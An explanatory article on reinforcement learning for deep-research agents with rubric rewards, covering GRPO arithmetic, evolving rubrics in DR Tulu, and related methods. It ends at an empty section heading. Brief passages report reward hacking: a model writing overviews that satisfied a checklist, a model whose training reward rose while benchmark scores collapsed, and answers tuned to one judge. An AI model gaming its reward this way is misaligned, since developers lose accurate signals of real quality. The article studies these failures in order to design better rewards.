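# Evolving Rubrics for Deep-Research Agents: Training Against Criteria That Models Write and Revise

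## How a rubric becomes a training signal for a research agent

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches and reads sources over many steps, then writes a long, cited report. OpenAI launched its Deep Research product in February 2025, Google and Perplexity sell similar products, and several academic groups have released open versions. Developers improve these agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each complete attempt, including the searches and final report, a rollout.

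The hard part of training a research agent is scoring its reports, because there is no answer key for a long report on bicycle-helmet laws, whereas a program can check the solution to an equation. One substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question, which a second model, the judge, uses to mark the report. In most early work the rubric stayed the same throughout training. More recently, researchers have tried evolving rubrics, in which a model adds and drops criteria as the policy changes. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used evolving rubrics to train DR Tulu-8B, which they describe as the first fully open model trained directly for long, open-ended research.

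### What the agent does

DR Tulu-8B is an eight-billion-parameter model trained from Qwen3-8B, an open general-purpose model. At each step, the model can think, call a tool, answer, or cite. Thinking means writing out reasoning about what to do next. The tools are a web search that returns snippets, a browser that returns the text of a page, and a search over scientific papers that returns paragraphs. Answering produces the final report and ends the attempt. Within the answer, the model cites a source by wrapping a claim in a tag that carries the identifier of the supporting snippet.

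After every step, the software appends the new text, including any tool output, to the policy's context, and the policy uses that full context to choose its next action. For a question about helmet laws, the policy might search for papers, reason about which studies controlled for traffic, visit a government statistics page and then write the report. Shao and colleagues cap a rollout at ten tool calls. OpenAI's product uses somewhat different tools. In *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI describes training on real-world tasks that require a browser and Python, and it also promises clear citations.

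### Why short questions do not teach long reports

Most open research agents before DR Tulu learned from short questions with known answers, such as the name of a person or the year of an event. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program or a model compares the policy's answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. This can teach a policy to search, since one that never searches will miss many of the answers. But the reward depends only on the final short answer, so a policy can earn full reward without learning to write a report that covers the right studies, shows how far the evidence supports each claim and identifies where the sources disagree.

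Shao and colleagues tested several of these agents, with search, on four long-answer benchmarks. Search-R1-7B averaged 14.9 points out of 100 and ASearcher-Web-7B averaged 10.3. Qwen3-8B, with no research training, averaged 36.5 when given ten search snippets along with the question. The comparison is rough because the older agents do not write citations, which greatly lowers their scores on one of the benchmarks. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent whose training also centred on short questions, averaged 50.0. So training on short questions doesn't prevent an agent from writing good reports, but it doesn't reliably teach it to write them either.

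A cleaner test comes from the stage before reinforcement learning, in which DR Tulu imitates example transcripts from stronger systems. When Shao and colleagues removed the long-form examples, scores fell substantially on all the long-form benchmarks, but removing the short-form examples instead hardly changed those scores. Training on long-form questions seems to help with short-form ones more than the reverse. Reinforcement learning on long-form questions alone raised the average on three short-answer test sets from 58.0 to 61.3.

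### From criteria to a number

Each criterion in a rubric is a sentence that a judge can check against a report, and each has a weight. A positive weight marks something wanted, a negative weight a fault. In DR Tulu the judge is GPT-4.1-mini. It receives the question, the final report and a single criterion, and gives a mark of 0, 1 or 2, which the training code halves to 0, 0.5 or 1. The score of report *y* on question *x* is then

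$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{x,k}\,\mathrm{JUDGE}(r_{x,k},y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_{x,k}>0} w_{x,k}}$$

where *r* stands for a criterion, *w* for its weight and *K* for the number of criteria. The top line adds up the weighted judgements, faults included. The bottom line adds up the positive weights only.

Take an invented rubric for the helmet question and two invented reports.

| Criterion | Weight | Judgement, report A | Judgement, report B |
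|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the size of the change in head injuries after a law | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Discusses whether fewer people cycled afterwards | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separates the law from other road-safety measures | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies long passages from its sources | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The positive weights sum to 6. Report A scores (3 + 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Report B scores (1 − 2) / 6, or about −0.17. Its score is negative because the fault subtracts 2 and the wanted content adds only 1, and the formula has no minimum of zero. Scores on this rubric can range from −2/6 to 1. Negative scores also occur in practice. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics include harmful behaviours with negative weights, ASearcher-Web-7B averaged −13.0 on the 100-point scale.

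Other groups prefer a score that stays between 0 and 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault that a report avoids and divide by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. Report A would then get 0.75 and report B 0.125. For a given rubric, this only shifts and shrinks the scale, so the reports keep their order and the gaps between their scores keep their proportions. The choice therefore has no effect on learning if the rubric supplies the whole reward, as the arithmetic of GRPO below will show. It matters when a developer adds other rewards. Shao and colleagues, for example, also give DR Tulu small rewards for correct formatting, for making up to three searches and for citations that support its claims.

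### Where rubric rewards came from

Researchers first used rubrics to evaluate models. HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with detailed criteria written by physicians. Expert-written criteria are expensive, and a training run needs thousands of rubrics.

OpenAI was already training a research agent on rubrics by early 2025. According to its *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025), the training data for deep research ranged from tasks with checkable answers to open-ended tasks with accompanying rubrics, and a model that reasons step by step graded the responses. OpenAI does not say in its account of the training who wrote the rubrics or whether they changed during training. The card is good evidence that a leading company used the method on a research agent, but it does not show how much the method contributed.

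Published experiments followed in July 2025, at first on tasks without search. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, based on a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B against these criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their formula treats a checkable answer as a special case, a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. The variant that did best had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a judge's overall mark without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is in one respect more convincing, because GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, and a model may learn to write answers that one particular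 judge scores highly.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own questions and compared several sources of reward. The trained model scored 23.9% when the judge graded answers with neither a rubric nor a reference answer, and 31.7% when the judge had only the reference answer. Training with a rubric written without the reference answer gave 32.0%, one written with it gave 35.9%, and the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%. The reference answer alone therefore provided most of the gain over 23.9%, but open research questions tend to lack a good reference answer.

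In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) worked on instruction following, also without search. They generated checklists for 130,000 user instructions by showing a model several responses of uneven quality and asking it to list the ways they could fail. They trained the model with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of a better and a worse response. Because a model learns little from two responses of similar quality, they discarded 60% of the pairs and kept those that differed most on at least one criterion. Of the methods they compared, only theirs improved the model on all five benchmarks.

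About 4,000 of DR Tulu's roughly 9,000 reinforcement-learning questions come from the Rubrics as Rewards data and start with the rubrics supplied there. Rubrics are also used where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, covers work that penalises spurious steps in mathematical solutions that checking only the final answer would miss.

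### From a number to an update

Whether training should encourage a report depends on how its score compares with what the policy usually gets on that question. A score of 0.6 is good if the policy usually gets 0.3, but bad if it usually gets 0.9. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the policy's expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning without search, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which reduces the computing resources needed by removing this second network. Instead, the policy answers the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. DR Tulu uses groups of eight.

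For each rollout GRPO computes an advantage: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the reward of a rollout, for now simply its rubric score, and *G* is the size of the group. Suppose four reports on one question score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, and the deviations from it are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Their squares sum to 0.08; a quarter of that is 0.02, whose square root, about 0.141, is the standard deviation. The advantages come to about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (This divides by the number of reports, as in the formula of *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models. Software that divides by one less would give ±1.22.)

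The update makes the text of the first report more probable and the text of the last less probable, within limits that keep each step small. The two middle reports have no effect. Every token that the policy wrote in a rollout, including its reasoning and search queries, gets the same advantage, although the judge scored only the finished report. A pointless search in the best rollout therefore becomes more probable along with the useful ones, and such errors can average out only over many rollouts. The trainer excludes the text that the tools returned, since the policy did not write it.

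If all four reports instead score 0.6, every deviation is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all four advantages are exactly 0 and the scores don't change the policy. The same happens if all four reports are excellent and score 0.95, or all four are dreadful and score 0.1. At most, the policy is still pulled weakly towards the original model by a term that many versions of GRPO include for stability.

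Near-ties cause a different problem. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce the same advantages as before, +1.41 and −1.41, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little. With a rubric, when the reports are nearly level, a small error by the judge can affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

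### How a fixed rubric goes stale

A criterion that every report meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every score, so subtracting the mean removes it. Suppose that 0.4 of every score in the first example comes from a criterion that all four reports meet. Without it, the scores would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the advantages would still be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Only criteria with discriminative power, meaning those on which the current rollouts differ, influence what the policy learns.

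Training gradually reduces a rubric's ability to separate reports. As the policy improves, its reports meet the easier criteria every time, and one by one those criteria stop distinguishing between reports. The average score climbs meanwhile, so a developer who watches only the average sees steady progress. Eventually, differences in score may depend on only one or two criteria out of ten, perhaps the least important or the hardest to judge. When these stop separating the reports too, the policy stops learning from that question.

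Researchers first measured the effect in mathematics. In *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale training for mathematical reasoning without search, the share of problems that the policy solved on every attempt kept rising during training, and those problems contributed no gradient. *DAPO* discarded problems that the policy always or never solved and drew replacements until the batch was full. This change, the last of several, raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 42% to 50%.

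Evidence from rubric training is more limited. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a model without search on general tasks and checked 100 fixed questions at intervals. The share of groups in which every response received exactly the same score was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. These ties wasted a lot of computation, but they don't show that a fixed rubric becomes less useful as training continues, because the same model was also learning to write the rubrics. The responses may also have become more alike, leaving few differences for even a sharper rubric to capture. The figures do show that exact ties are common even when rubrics replace right-or-wrong marking.

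Discarding questions wastes rollouts, which are slow for a research agent because each one involves real searches. DR Tulu's final run took 70 days, with limits on the search services as the bottleneck. Discarding also makes less sense here than in mathematics, because an agent has nothing more to learn from an equation it has solved, whereas a report that meets all ten criteria can still be mediocre. The alternative is to keep the question and change the criteria. DeepSeekMath did something similar with reward models. It noted that an old reward model may no longer suit the current policy, and it experimented with retraining the model on the policy's newer outputs. DR Tulu updates its rubrics by writing new criteria from the current reports and dropping criteria that no longer distinguish between those reports.

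A second reason to revise a rubric, which applies even when scores don't tie, is that anyone who writes criteria before training has to guess what the policy will do. Viswanathan and colleagues found in early runs that their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, apparently because an overview satisfied the checklist. This is a small case of reward hacking, in which the training score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. No checklist item had ruled out overviews, so the researchers manually added one general requirement about directness and tone to every checklist.

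Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (giving a language model retrieved documents to work from). The starting rubric had one criterion, that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some rollouts contained Python code. In one published example, the model wrote a program to load and clean a file of survey responses, as if the request concerned a questionnaire. Few people would think to include a criterion against answering in Python in a rubric for a literature survey. In the run with evolving criteria, the rubric gained criteria penalizing irrelevant code after such code appeared, and these responses became rarer than in the run with the fixed rubric. Because the experiment used one question and a deliberately thin rubric, it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't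 show how often it matters.

A rubric written before training can miss new facts as well as new faults. Its writer knows at most what a first search found. An agent that searches ten times in each of eight rollouts may find a later trial or a retraction that changes the answer, but the rubric gives no credit for a finding it doesn't mention, however accurate the judge is. Shao and colleagues make this a main argument for revising criteria during training, though they illustrate it with a schematic drawing of what each kind of rubric covers, not a count of the findings a fixed rubric misses.

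## Writing the first rubric for a research question

A rubric that will be revised during training still needs starting criteria, and these can affect the whole run. DR Tulu treats them as persistent criteria, scoring reports against them until the end of training and dropping only the evolving criteria that it adds later. A wrong criterion in the first rubric therefore stays in use throughout, although evolving criteria can make up for an omission.

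### Four sources of criteria

Using one general rubric for every question takes the least work, because a developer writes it only once. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert report writing, uses a shared scheme with 101 items. But a general item, such as whether the report covers the main evidence, requires the judge to work out what that evidence is. If the question is about helmet laws, for example, a small judge model may lack the knowledge to do this.

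A closed-book rubric takes one model call per question and can name what matters for that question, as far as the generator can recall it. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that such rubrics typically check surface qualities such as clarity and coherence, and miss the specialist knowledge a good answer depends on.

A search-based rubric requires a search and a longer prompt, but it lets the generator use a trial published after its training ended. The generator still misses anything the search didn't return, and it may copy a mistake from a page it retrieved.

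People can also write the criteria, but it takes a long time. Sharma and colleagues (2025) built *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for deep-research agents, with over 2,800 hours of human work for about 2,500 criteria. That is more than an hour per criterion, though the total includes work on the questions. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, tests on 101 ResearchRubrics questions. If the benchmark has only those 101, each question took about 28 hours. At that rate, rubrics for DR Tulu's roughly 9,000 training questions would take about 250,000 hours, or a year of work for 125 people.

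So human-written criteria are used mostly in benchmarks. For *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, experts wrote 4,014 criteria, an average of 19.8 per task. They weighted each one and recorded whether the user had explicitly asked for it or would only expect it. Experts can tell which omissions would matter to a colleague, but they too write their criteria before any report exists.

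### A vague criterion made checkable

For the question of how researchers test AI systems that give medical advice, a closed-book generator might write the criterion "discusses benchmarks". Nearly any report on the subject will mention a benchmark. If all four reports in a group earn the mark, the criterion has no effect on the advantages. If only some earn it, the reason may be unclear, because the criterion doesn't specify how much discussion is enough.

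A generator that can see search results could write the criterion "states that HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations". The judge then only has to look for the figure and doesn't need to know about medical benchmarks. Suppose this criterion has weight 1 in a rubric whose weights sum to 5, and every report earns 3 points on the rest. If three reports give the correct figure and the fourth gives 500, the correct reports each score 0.8 and the wrong one scores 0.6. The advantages are about +0.58 for each correct report and −1.73 for the wrong one.

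Suppose the generator misread its source and put 500 into the criterion. A judge that applies the criterion perfectly will deny the mark to the three correct reports and give it to the fourth, which is false. The scores become 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and every advantage changes sign, which the criterion "Discusses benchmarks" could not have caused. Training then makes the false report more probable, and pushes three times as hard for it as against each correct report.

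Giving the criterion a smaller weight would not help, because the reports tie on everything else and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever the weight. If no report gives the false figure, all four score zero on the criterion and it does no harm, but the first rollout that does give it will be rewarded for the mistake.

Mei and colleagues report a real case in which a user who identified as a neurologist asked about stroke prevention for a 72-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A small model ran a search and then wrote a rubric that gave credit for recommending that warfarin overlap with a newer type of anticoagulant. Standard practice for most such patients is to switch directly, so an answer that followed the guidelines would not have earned that credit. Mei and colleagues suspect that the error came from outdated or marginal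 sources, so the search may have caused it.

A precise criterion can be unfair even when its fact is right, because a good report might discuss other medical benchmarks and leave HealthBench out. One compromise is to set a threshold, such as "names at least two medical benchmarks and explains who wrote the criteria for each". This is still easy to check, but it requires a judge that can tell whether the explanations are true.

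### What searching first added in DR Tulu

To write the first rubric for a question, DR Tulu searches the web once before training, using the original question as the query. It then gives the question and the retrieved documents to GPT-4.1, which writes the persistent criteria.

To measure how much the search helped, Shao and colleagues trained an early version of the agent for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric and no evolving criteria. The agent itself searched in all of these runs. The general rubric was a simple prompt for the judge to score the whole report. Of the four benchmarks, SQAv2 tests the synthesis of scientific literature and grades the citations, while DeepResearchBench has 100 expert-designed tasks from many fields.

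| Benchmark | Starting checkpoint | General rubric | Closed-book rubrics | Search-based rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQAv2 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| HealthBench | 37.5 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| ResearchQA | 68.6 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.4 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Average | 54.7 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 |

Search-based rubrics give the best average score, two points above the starting model. But the whole gain comes from SQAv2, where the score rose by 9.4 points. The score rose by 0.4 on HealthBench and fell on the other two benchmarks. All the training questions in these runs came from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific questions, so the agent improved on the benchmark most like its training data. It improved on SQAv2 with every rubric, including the general one.

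Some of the SQAv2 gain may have little to do with the content of the rubric. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) breaks down DR Tulu's SQAv2 scores over the first 1,000 steps of its main run. The overall score rose from 72.3 to 86.7. Citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.6 and citation recall from 51.6 to 76.1, but the score for covering the expected content rose only from 81.4 to 84.8. The improvement was therefore largely in how the agent cites. Shao and colleagues found comparable performance when they continued one run with and without the separate citation reward, which is evidence against that reward being the main cause.

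Search-based rubrics beat closed-book rubrics by 1.1 points on average, mainly because of HealthBench and DeepResearchBench. On those two benchmarks, training on closed-book rubrics made the agent worse than it had been at the start, while search-based rubrics left it about where it started. On SQAv2, the closed-book rubrics did slightly better. Searching first seems to have kept the agent from getting worse on unfamiliar kinds of question more than it improved it, but even that is tentative because the gaps are small and the scores have no margins of error.

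### Evidence first, question second

Zhu and colleagues think a better search would not solve the problem, because a question contains little information about what evidence exists. Their method, DeepRubric, gathers evidence first and then writes both the question and the rubric from it.

The software picks a topic from one of two document collections, Wikipedia or the papers in OpenScholar. It turns the topic into a broad question and retrieves documents for it. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 reads them and proposes narrower questions, and the software retrieves documents for each. The model keeps a narrower question only if some of the documents help to answer it. The process repeats to a depth of three, with at most six branches at the top and fewer further down. This produces an evidence tree of about 55 questions. For example, a tree about bicycle helmets might start with what helmet laws achieve,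 branch into the number of people cycling, and end at a leaf about traffic counts before and after one country's law.

The model then works back up from the leaves, merging their content into broader summaries. At the top, it writes a single research question and criteria based on the leaves it considers worth keeping. Each rubric has seven criteria on average. About 58% of the criteria are factual and come with supporting documents. The rest concern comparison or reasoning and have none.

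A second model, GPT-5.1, checks whether the documents support the criteria and whether the question asks for what they reward. It revised 91.5% of the drafts, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged. Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same result with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reviser, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.1 in particular. To compare the alternatives, they trained the agent on the same questions for 75 steps with each kind of rubric. The agent searched a local collection during training and the live web during evaluation.

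| Rubric | Average on SQAv2, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, no revision | 65.6 |
| Closed-book | 64.8 |
| Search-based | 63.3 |

The model scored 60.8 before this training, so every kind of rubric helped. Closed-book rubrics beat search-based ones, the reverse of the DR Tulu result. The two experiments differ in their questions, document collections and length of training, and any of these could explain the reversal. Search-based rubrics may have done worse here because a single search on a broad question returns passages about only part of it, and the generator then writes criteria about only that part. Searching once before writing a rubric does not reliably produce a better rubric than not searching at all.

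Zhu and colleagues also tested the criteria without training anything. They took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, and had a judge score both versions. The original scored higher in 93.9% of the pairs with evidence-tree rubrics and in 86.8% with search-based rubrics. A judge can only use a rubric to detect a false date if one of the criteria depends on that date, so the result is consistent with the idea that evidence trees produce more specific criteria. However, the tree rubrics had an advantage because the questions had been written to match them.

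After 140 steps, the full DeepRubric method averaged 68.3 on the three benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 1,900 steps, and put the training time at 750 GPU-hours for DeepRubric and 9,700 for DR Tulu. Waiting for live searches inflates DR Tulu's figure, so the number of rollouts is a better measure. DeepRubric used about 72,000 and DR Tulu about 486,000, nearly seven times as many. DR Tulu's training continued past 1,900 steps, however, and the final scores that Shao and colleagues report average 69.8 on the same benchmarks, after about 27,000 GPU-hours. When Zhu and colleagues doubled both the number of questions and the training steps, DeepRubric reached 69.4, a strong result for a rubric that never changes during training.

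The method generates its own questions, so it cannot produce a rubric for an existing one. Its questions reflect what Wikipedia and published papers contain, which may differ from what users want to know. This matters less for a benchmark, whose makers are free to choose the questions. *DRBench Pro* (2026) uses a similar construction, in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes the question and the criteria from the same graph of linked pages. Each criterion checks whether the report covers the relationship between the two things connected by one link.

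### Researching the rubric

Mei and colleagues, at Fudan University and the social media company Xiaohongshu, keep the question and put more effort into the search. In their method, DR-Rubric, a research agent investigates each question before anyone tries to answer it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026) that NeurIPS has accepted the paper and that Xiaohongshu uses the method in its business.

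In the first stage, the agent receives the question with instructions to collect what a grader would need. It lists the facts that a correct answer must contain, identifies the main viewpoints if the subject is disputed, separates surface knowledge from expert knowledge, and predicts the mistakes that models are likely to make. It searches for up to ten steps, using earlier findings to choose later searches, and stops early when it finds little new. For most questions, the evidence levels off at about twelve items after six to eight steps.

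In the second stage, a model turns this evidence into criteria in a single pass. The prompt instructs the model not to answer the question and to set thresholds that the evidence shows are realistic. Some criteria describe a fault to avoid. For example, one published criterion is that the response should not claim that standard attention, the core operation of most language models, takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. The judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the unweighted average.

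Mei and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions, changing only the source of the rubrics. The table gives the results on three benchmarks that require search. LocalSearchBench consists of multi-step questions about local businesses.

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 |
| Supplied with the training questions | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
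| DR-Rubric with GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 |
| DR-Rubric with Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 |

The GPT-5 rubrics did as well as the rubrics that came with the training data, including some written by experts, but not clearly better. When Mei and colleagues scored one of their models on 100, 400 and 800 questions from ResearchQA, its result varied between 70.4 and 72.6, so a lead of half a point means little. They did not include a run in which GPT-5 writes the rubrics without searching. The experiment therefore shows that a model can replace ready-made criteria, but it does not show how much the research stage, which was the main idea, contributes.

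The scores also depend on using a fixed collection of documents in place of the web. With live search, one DR-Rubric model fell from 72.6 to 65.8 on ResearchQA and from 39.9 to 31.7 on DeepResearchBench. With the fixed collection, DR Tulu scores 67.1 and 35.5 on these benchmarks, far below the 75.7 and 45.4 that Shao and colleagues report, so DR-Rubric's apparent lead over it is weak evidence of how the two would compare on the open web.

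Calling GPT-5 for every question can be expensive. Mei and colleagues also let the agent in training do the research and write the criteria itself. After each round of training, the improved agent wrote new rubrics for the next. By the third round it scored 72.4 on ResearchQA, but its score of 39.5 on DeepResearchBench was about where it had started. The original model did about as well when trained on the third-round rubrics alone, so the rubrics themselves were usable. But a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, collapsed in the fourth round. Its average on the three benchmarks fell from 51.1 to 22.7 while its average training reward rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

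The number of criteria in the first-round rubrics had no consistent effect on the agent's scores. Its average across the three search benchmarks was 48.7 with 5 to 8 criteria, 45.4 with 15 to 25, and 50.6 with 40 to 50. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, the shortest rubrics worked best.

### Making the criteria harder

A specific, correct rubric can still be too easy. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this before training. They built rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat, and trained models on them without search.

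Li and colleagues give their rubric generator an existing answer to the question, which keeps the criteria close to what answers contain. They also give it a list of principles, for example that each criterion should test one thing. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft rubrics separately, and a further step merges the drafts and resolves conflicts between them. The software then selects two answers that score highly on the merged rubric. A model compares them to find qualities that make an answer exceptional and that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and adds criteria for those qualities. In the paper's example, the rubric already checks whether code is correct, and the model adds a stricter criterion about handling an edge case within a set running time.

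They measured each step by training Qwen3-14B on medical questions. Training with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote directly gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Adding the existing answer and the principles raised the score to 63.8, merging drafts raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. On LLMEval-Med, a second medical benchmark, the harder criteria brought the largest gain of any step, from 75.6 to 79.5. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored only about 0.6 out of 1 on the finished rubrics, so they still left room for improvement.

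Merging drafts from several models tends to produce long rubrics, and every extra criterion means more work for the judge. *Rubricon* (2026) measured how well scores from generated rubrics agreed with scores from human-written ones on four benchmarks. Pooling five drafts raised the correlation from 0.364 to 0.402, but also raised the average number of criteria from about 21 to 103. Adding and removing criteria selectively gave a correlation of 0.428 with about 32 criteria.

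Unlike DR Tulu, Li and colleagues used only positive criteria, because adding negative ones lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge, which was often wrong about whether an answer had a fault. A developer with a weak judge might do better to reward an answer that "explains when to seek urgent care" than to penalize one that doesn't.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to research agents, because Li and colleagues did not test long tasks with many steps. Criteria taken from the best available answers may also be far too hard for a small policy to meet. Such a criterion has no effect on training until at least one report in a group meets it.

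## Revising the rubric while the agent trains

Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER), the method used to train DR Tulu, revises a question's rubric every time the question comes up in training. The persistent criteria stay in place, and a generator adds new ones based on the reports the agent has just written. A statistical rule then determines which additions to keep for next time.

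### One training step

Each step uses a batch of 32 questions. For each question, the algorithm that Shao and colleagues published runs in this order:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts, searching as it goes.
2. The generator, GPT-4.1, reads the question, the eight rollouts and the current rubric, and writes up to five new criteria, positive or negative.
3. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores all eight reports on the persistent criteria, the evolving criteria left from earlier visits to the question, and the new ones.
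4. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the policy.
5. For each evolving criterion, the software computes the standard deviation of its scores over the eight reports, and deletes the criterion if the result is zero.
6. The software ranks the remaining evolving criteria by standard deviation and keeps the top five.

The judge applies a new criterion to the same reports that prompted it, so the criterion affects rewards immediately. Criteria are deleted after the software computes the rewards, so a deletion takes effect only when the question next appears. With roughly 9,000 questions and 32 per step, each question returns about every 280 steps. In a run of 4,000 steps over 70 days, that is about once every five days, or 14 to 15 times in total. By the time the judge applies the remaining criteria again, the agent has been updated hundreds more times.

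The limit of five keeps down the number of judge calls. The run produced about a million reports, and the judge scores each one on a single criterion at a time. Each question has at least five persistent criteria, so these alone require more than five million calls. Each report can also be scored on up to ten evolving criteria, five old and five new. The training itself took about 27,000 GPU-hours on 16 GPUs.

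### What the generator sees

The generator receives all eight reports and the search results behind them, while the policy writes each report without access to the others. Shao and colleagues call this extra context privileged information. Comparing the reports makes it easier to identify what the better ones do, and pooling the searches gives the generator more evidence than any single rollout had. For example, if one rollout on helmet laws finds a study of cycling rates and another finds that a much-cited trial was retracted, the generator can turn both findings into criteria. It can also use a finding that a rollout retrieved but left out of its report.

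The generator does not run its own searches at this stage, so if all eight rollouts rely on the same mistaken page, the generator has nothing to check that page against.

Shao and colleagues also ran a version in which Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, was both generator and judge. Its context was too short for the search results, so they gave it only the final reports. After 1,000 steps, this version had gained 4.4 points over the starting checkpoint, compared with 5.7 for the version with the GPT models. So the method can work without the search results, at least for 1,000 steps. The experiment doesn't show how much those results contribute, because the generator and judge changed too.

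### What the generator is told to do

The prompt instructs the generator to write criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones. The generator should group the reports by quality, look for what distinguishes the groups, check whether the existing rubric covers those differences, and write criteria for whatever is missing. It should write one to five criteria, favoring two excellent ones over five mediocre ones, and may return an empty list if the rubric is already comprehensive.

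The generator must also avoid mirror criteria, such as "provides clear explanations" alongside "lacks clear explanations". If these had weights of 1 and −1, a clear report would score 1 and an unclear one −1, so clarity would count twice. Negative criteria should describe active mistakes, not the absence of something excellent.

Asking the generator to sort the reports by quality first carries a risk, because the generator then writes criteria to explain its overall judgment. If it tends to rate long or confident reports higher, that tendency could enter the rubric as a series of specific-looking requirements.

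The prompt's examples are fairly general, such as handling edge cases or confusing correlation with causation, but many of the criteria were more specific. Shao and colleagues used a search-equipped model to classify them, and it classified 52% of the evolving criteria as asserting a particular fact, compared with 22% of closed-book criteria.

### The judge and the other rewards

The judge's prompt doesn't define the middle mark on its three-level scale. The mark is still useful for the persistent criteria, because the prompt for the first rubric calls for several precise requirements in each criterion, and a report may meet only some of them. The judge's prompt also doesn't specify whether a criterion describes a merit or a fault. The judge rates how "appropriate" the report is on that criterion. If the judge gave a report a 2 for avoiding a fault, the formula would penalize the report for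 avoiding it.

Three auxiliary rewards cover things the rubric may miss. The search reward is the number of valid searches divided by three, capped at 1. The format reward gives 0.5 for placing the answer between the right tags, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one valid search query.

The citation reward takes more work. A model splits the report into claims, and a judge gives each cited claim two marks. Recall, *r*, is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision, *p*, is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 1 only if the claim doesn't need a citation. The two marks combine into

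$$f=\frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

with *f* set to 0 when both marks are 0. The reward is 0.6 times the average *f*, plus 0.4 times the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the agent really retrieved.

Suppose a report makes four claims. Two have full support, one has partial support from a relevant source, and one needs a citation but has none. Their values of *f* are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0, which average 0.67. If three of the report's four identifiers are genuine, the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.70.

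### Which criteria survive

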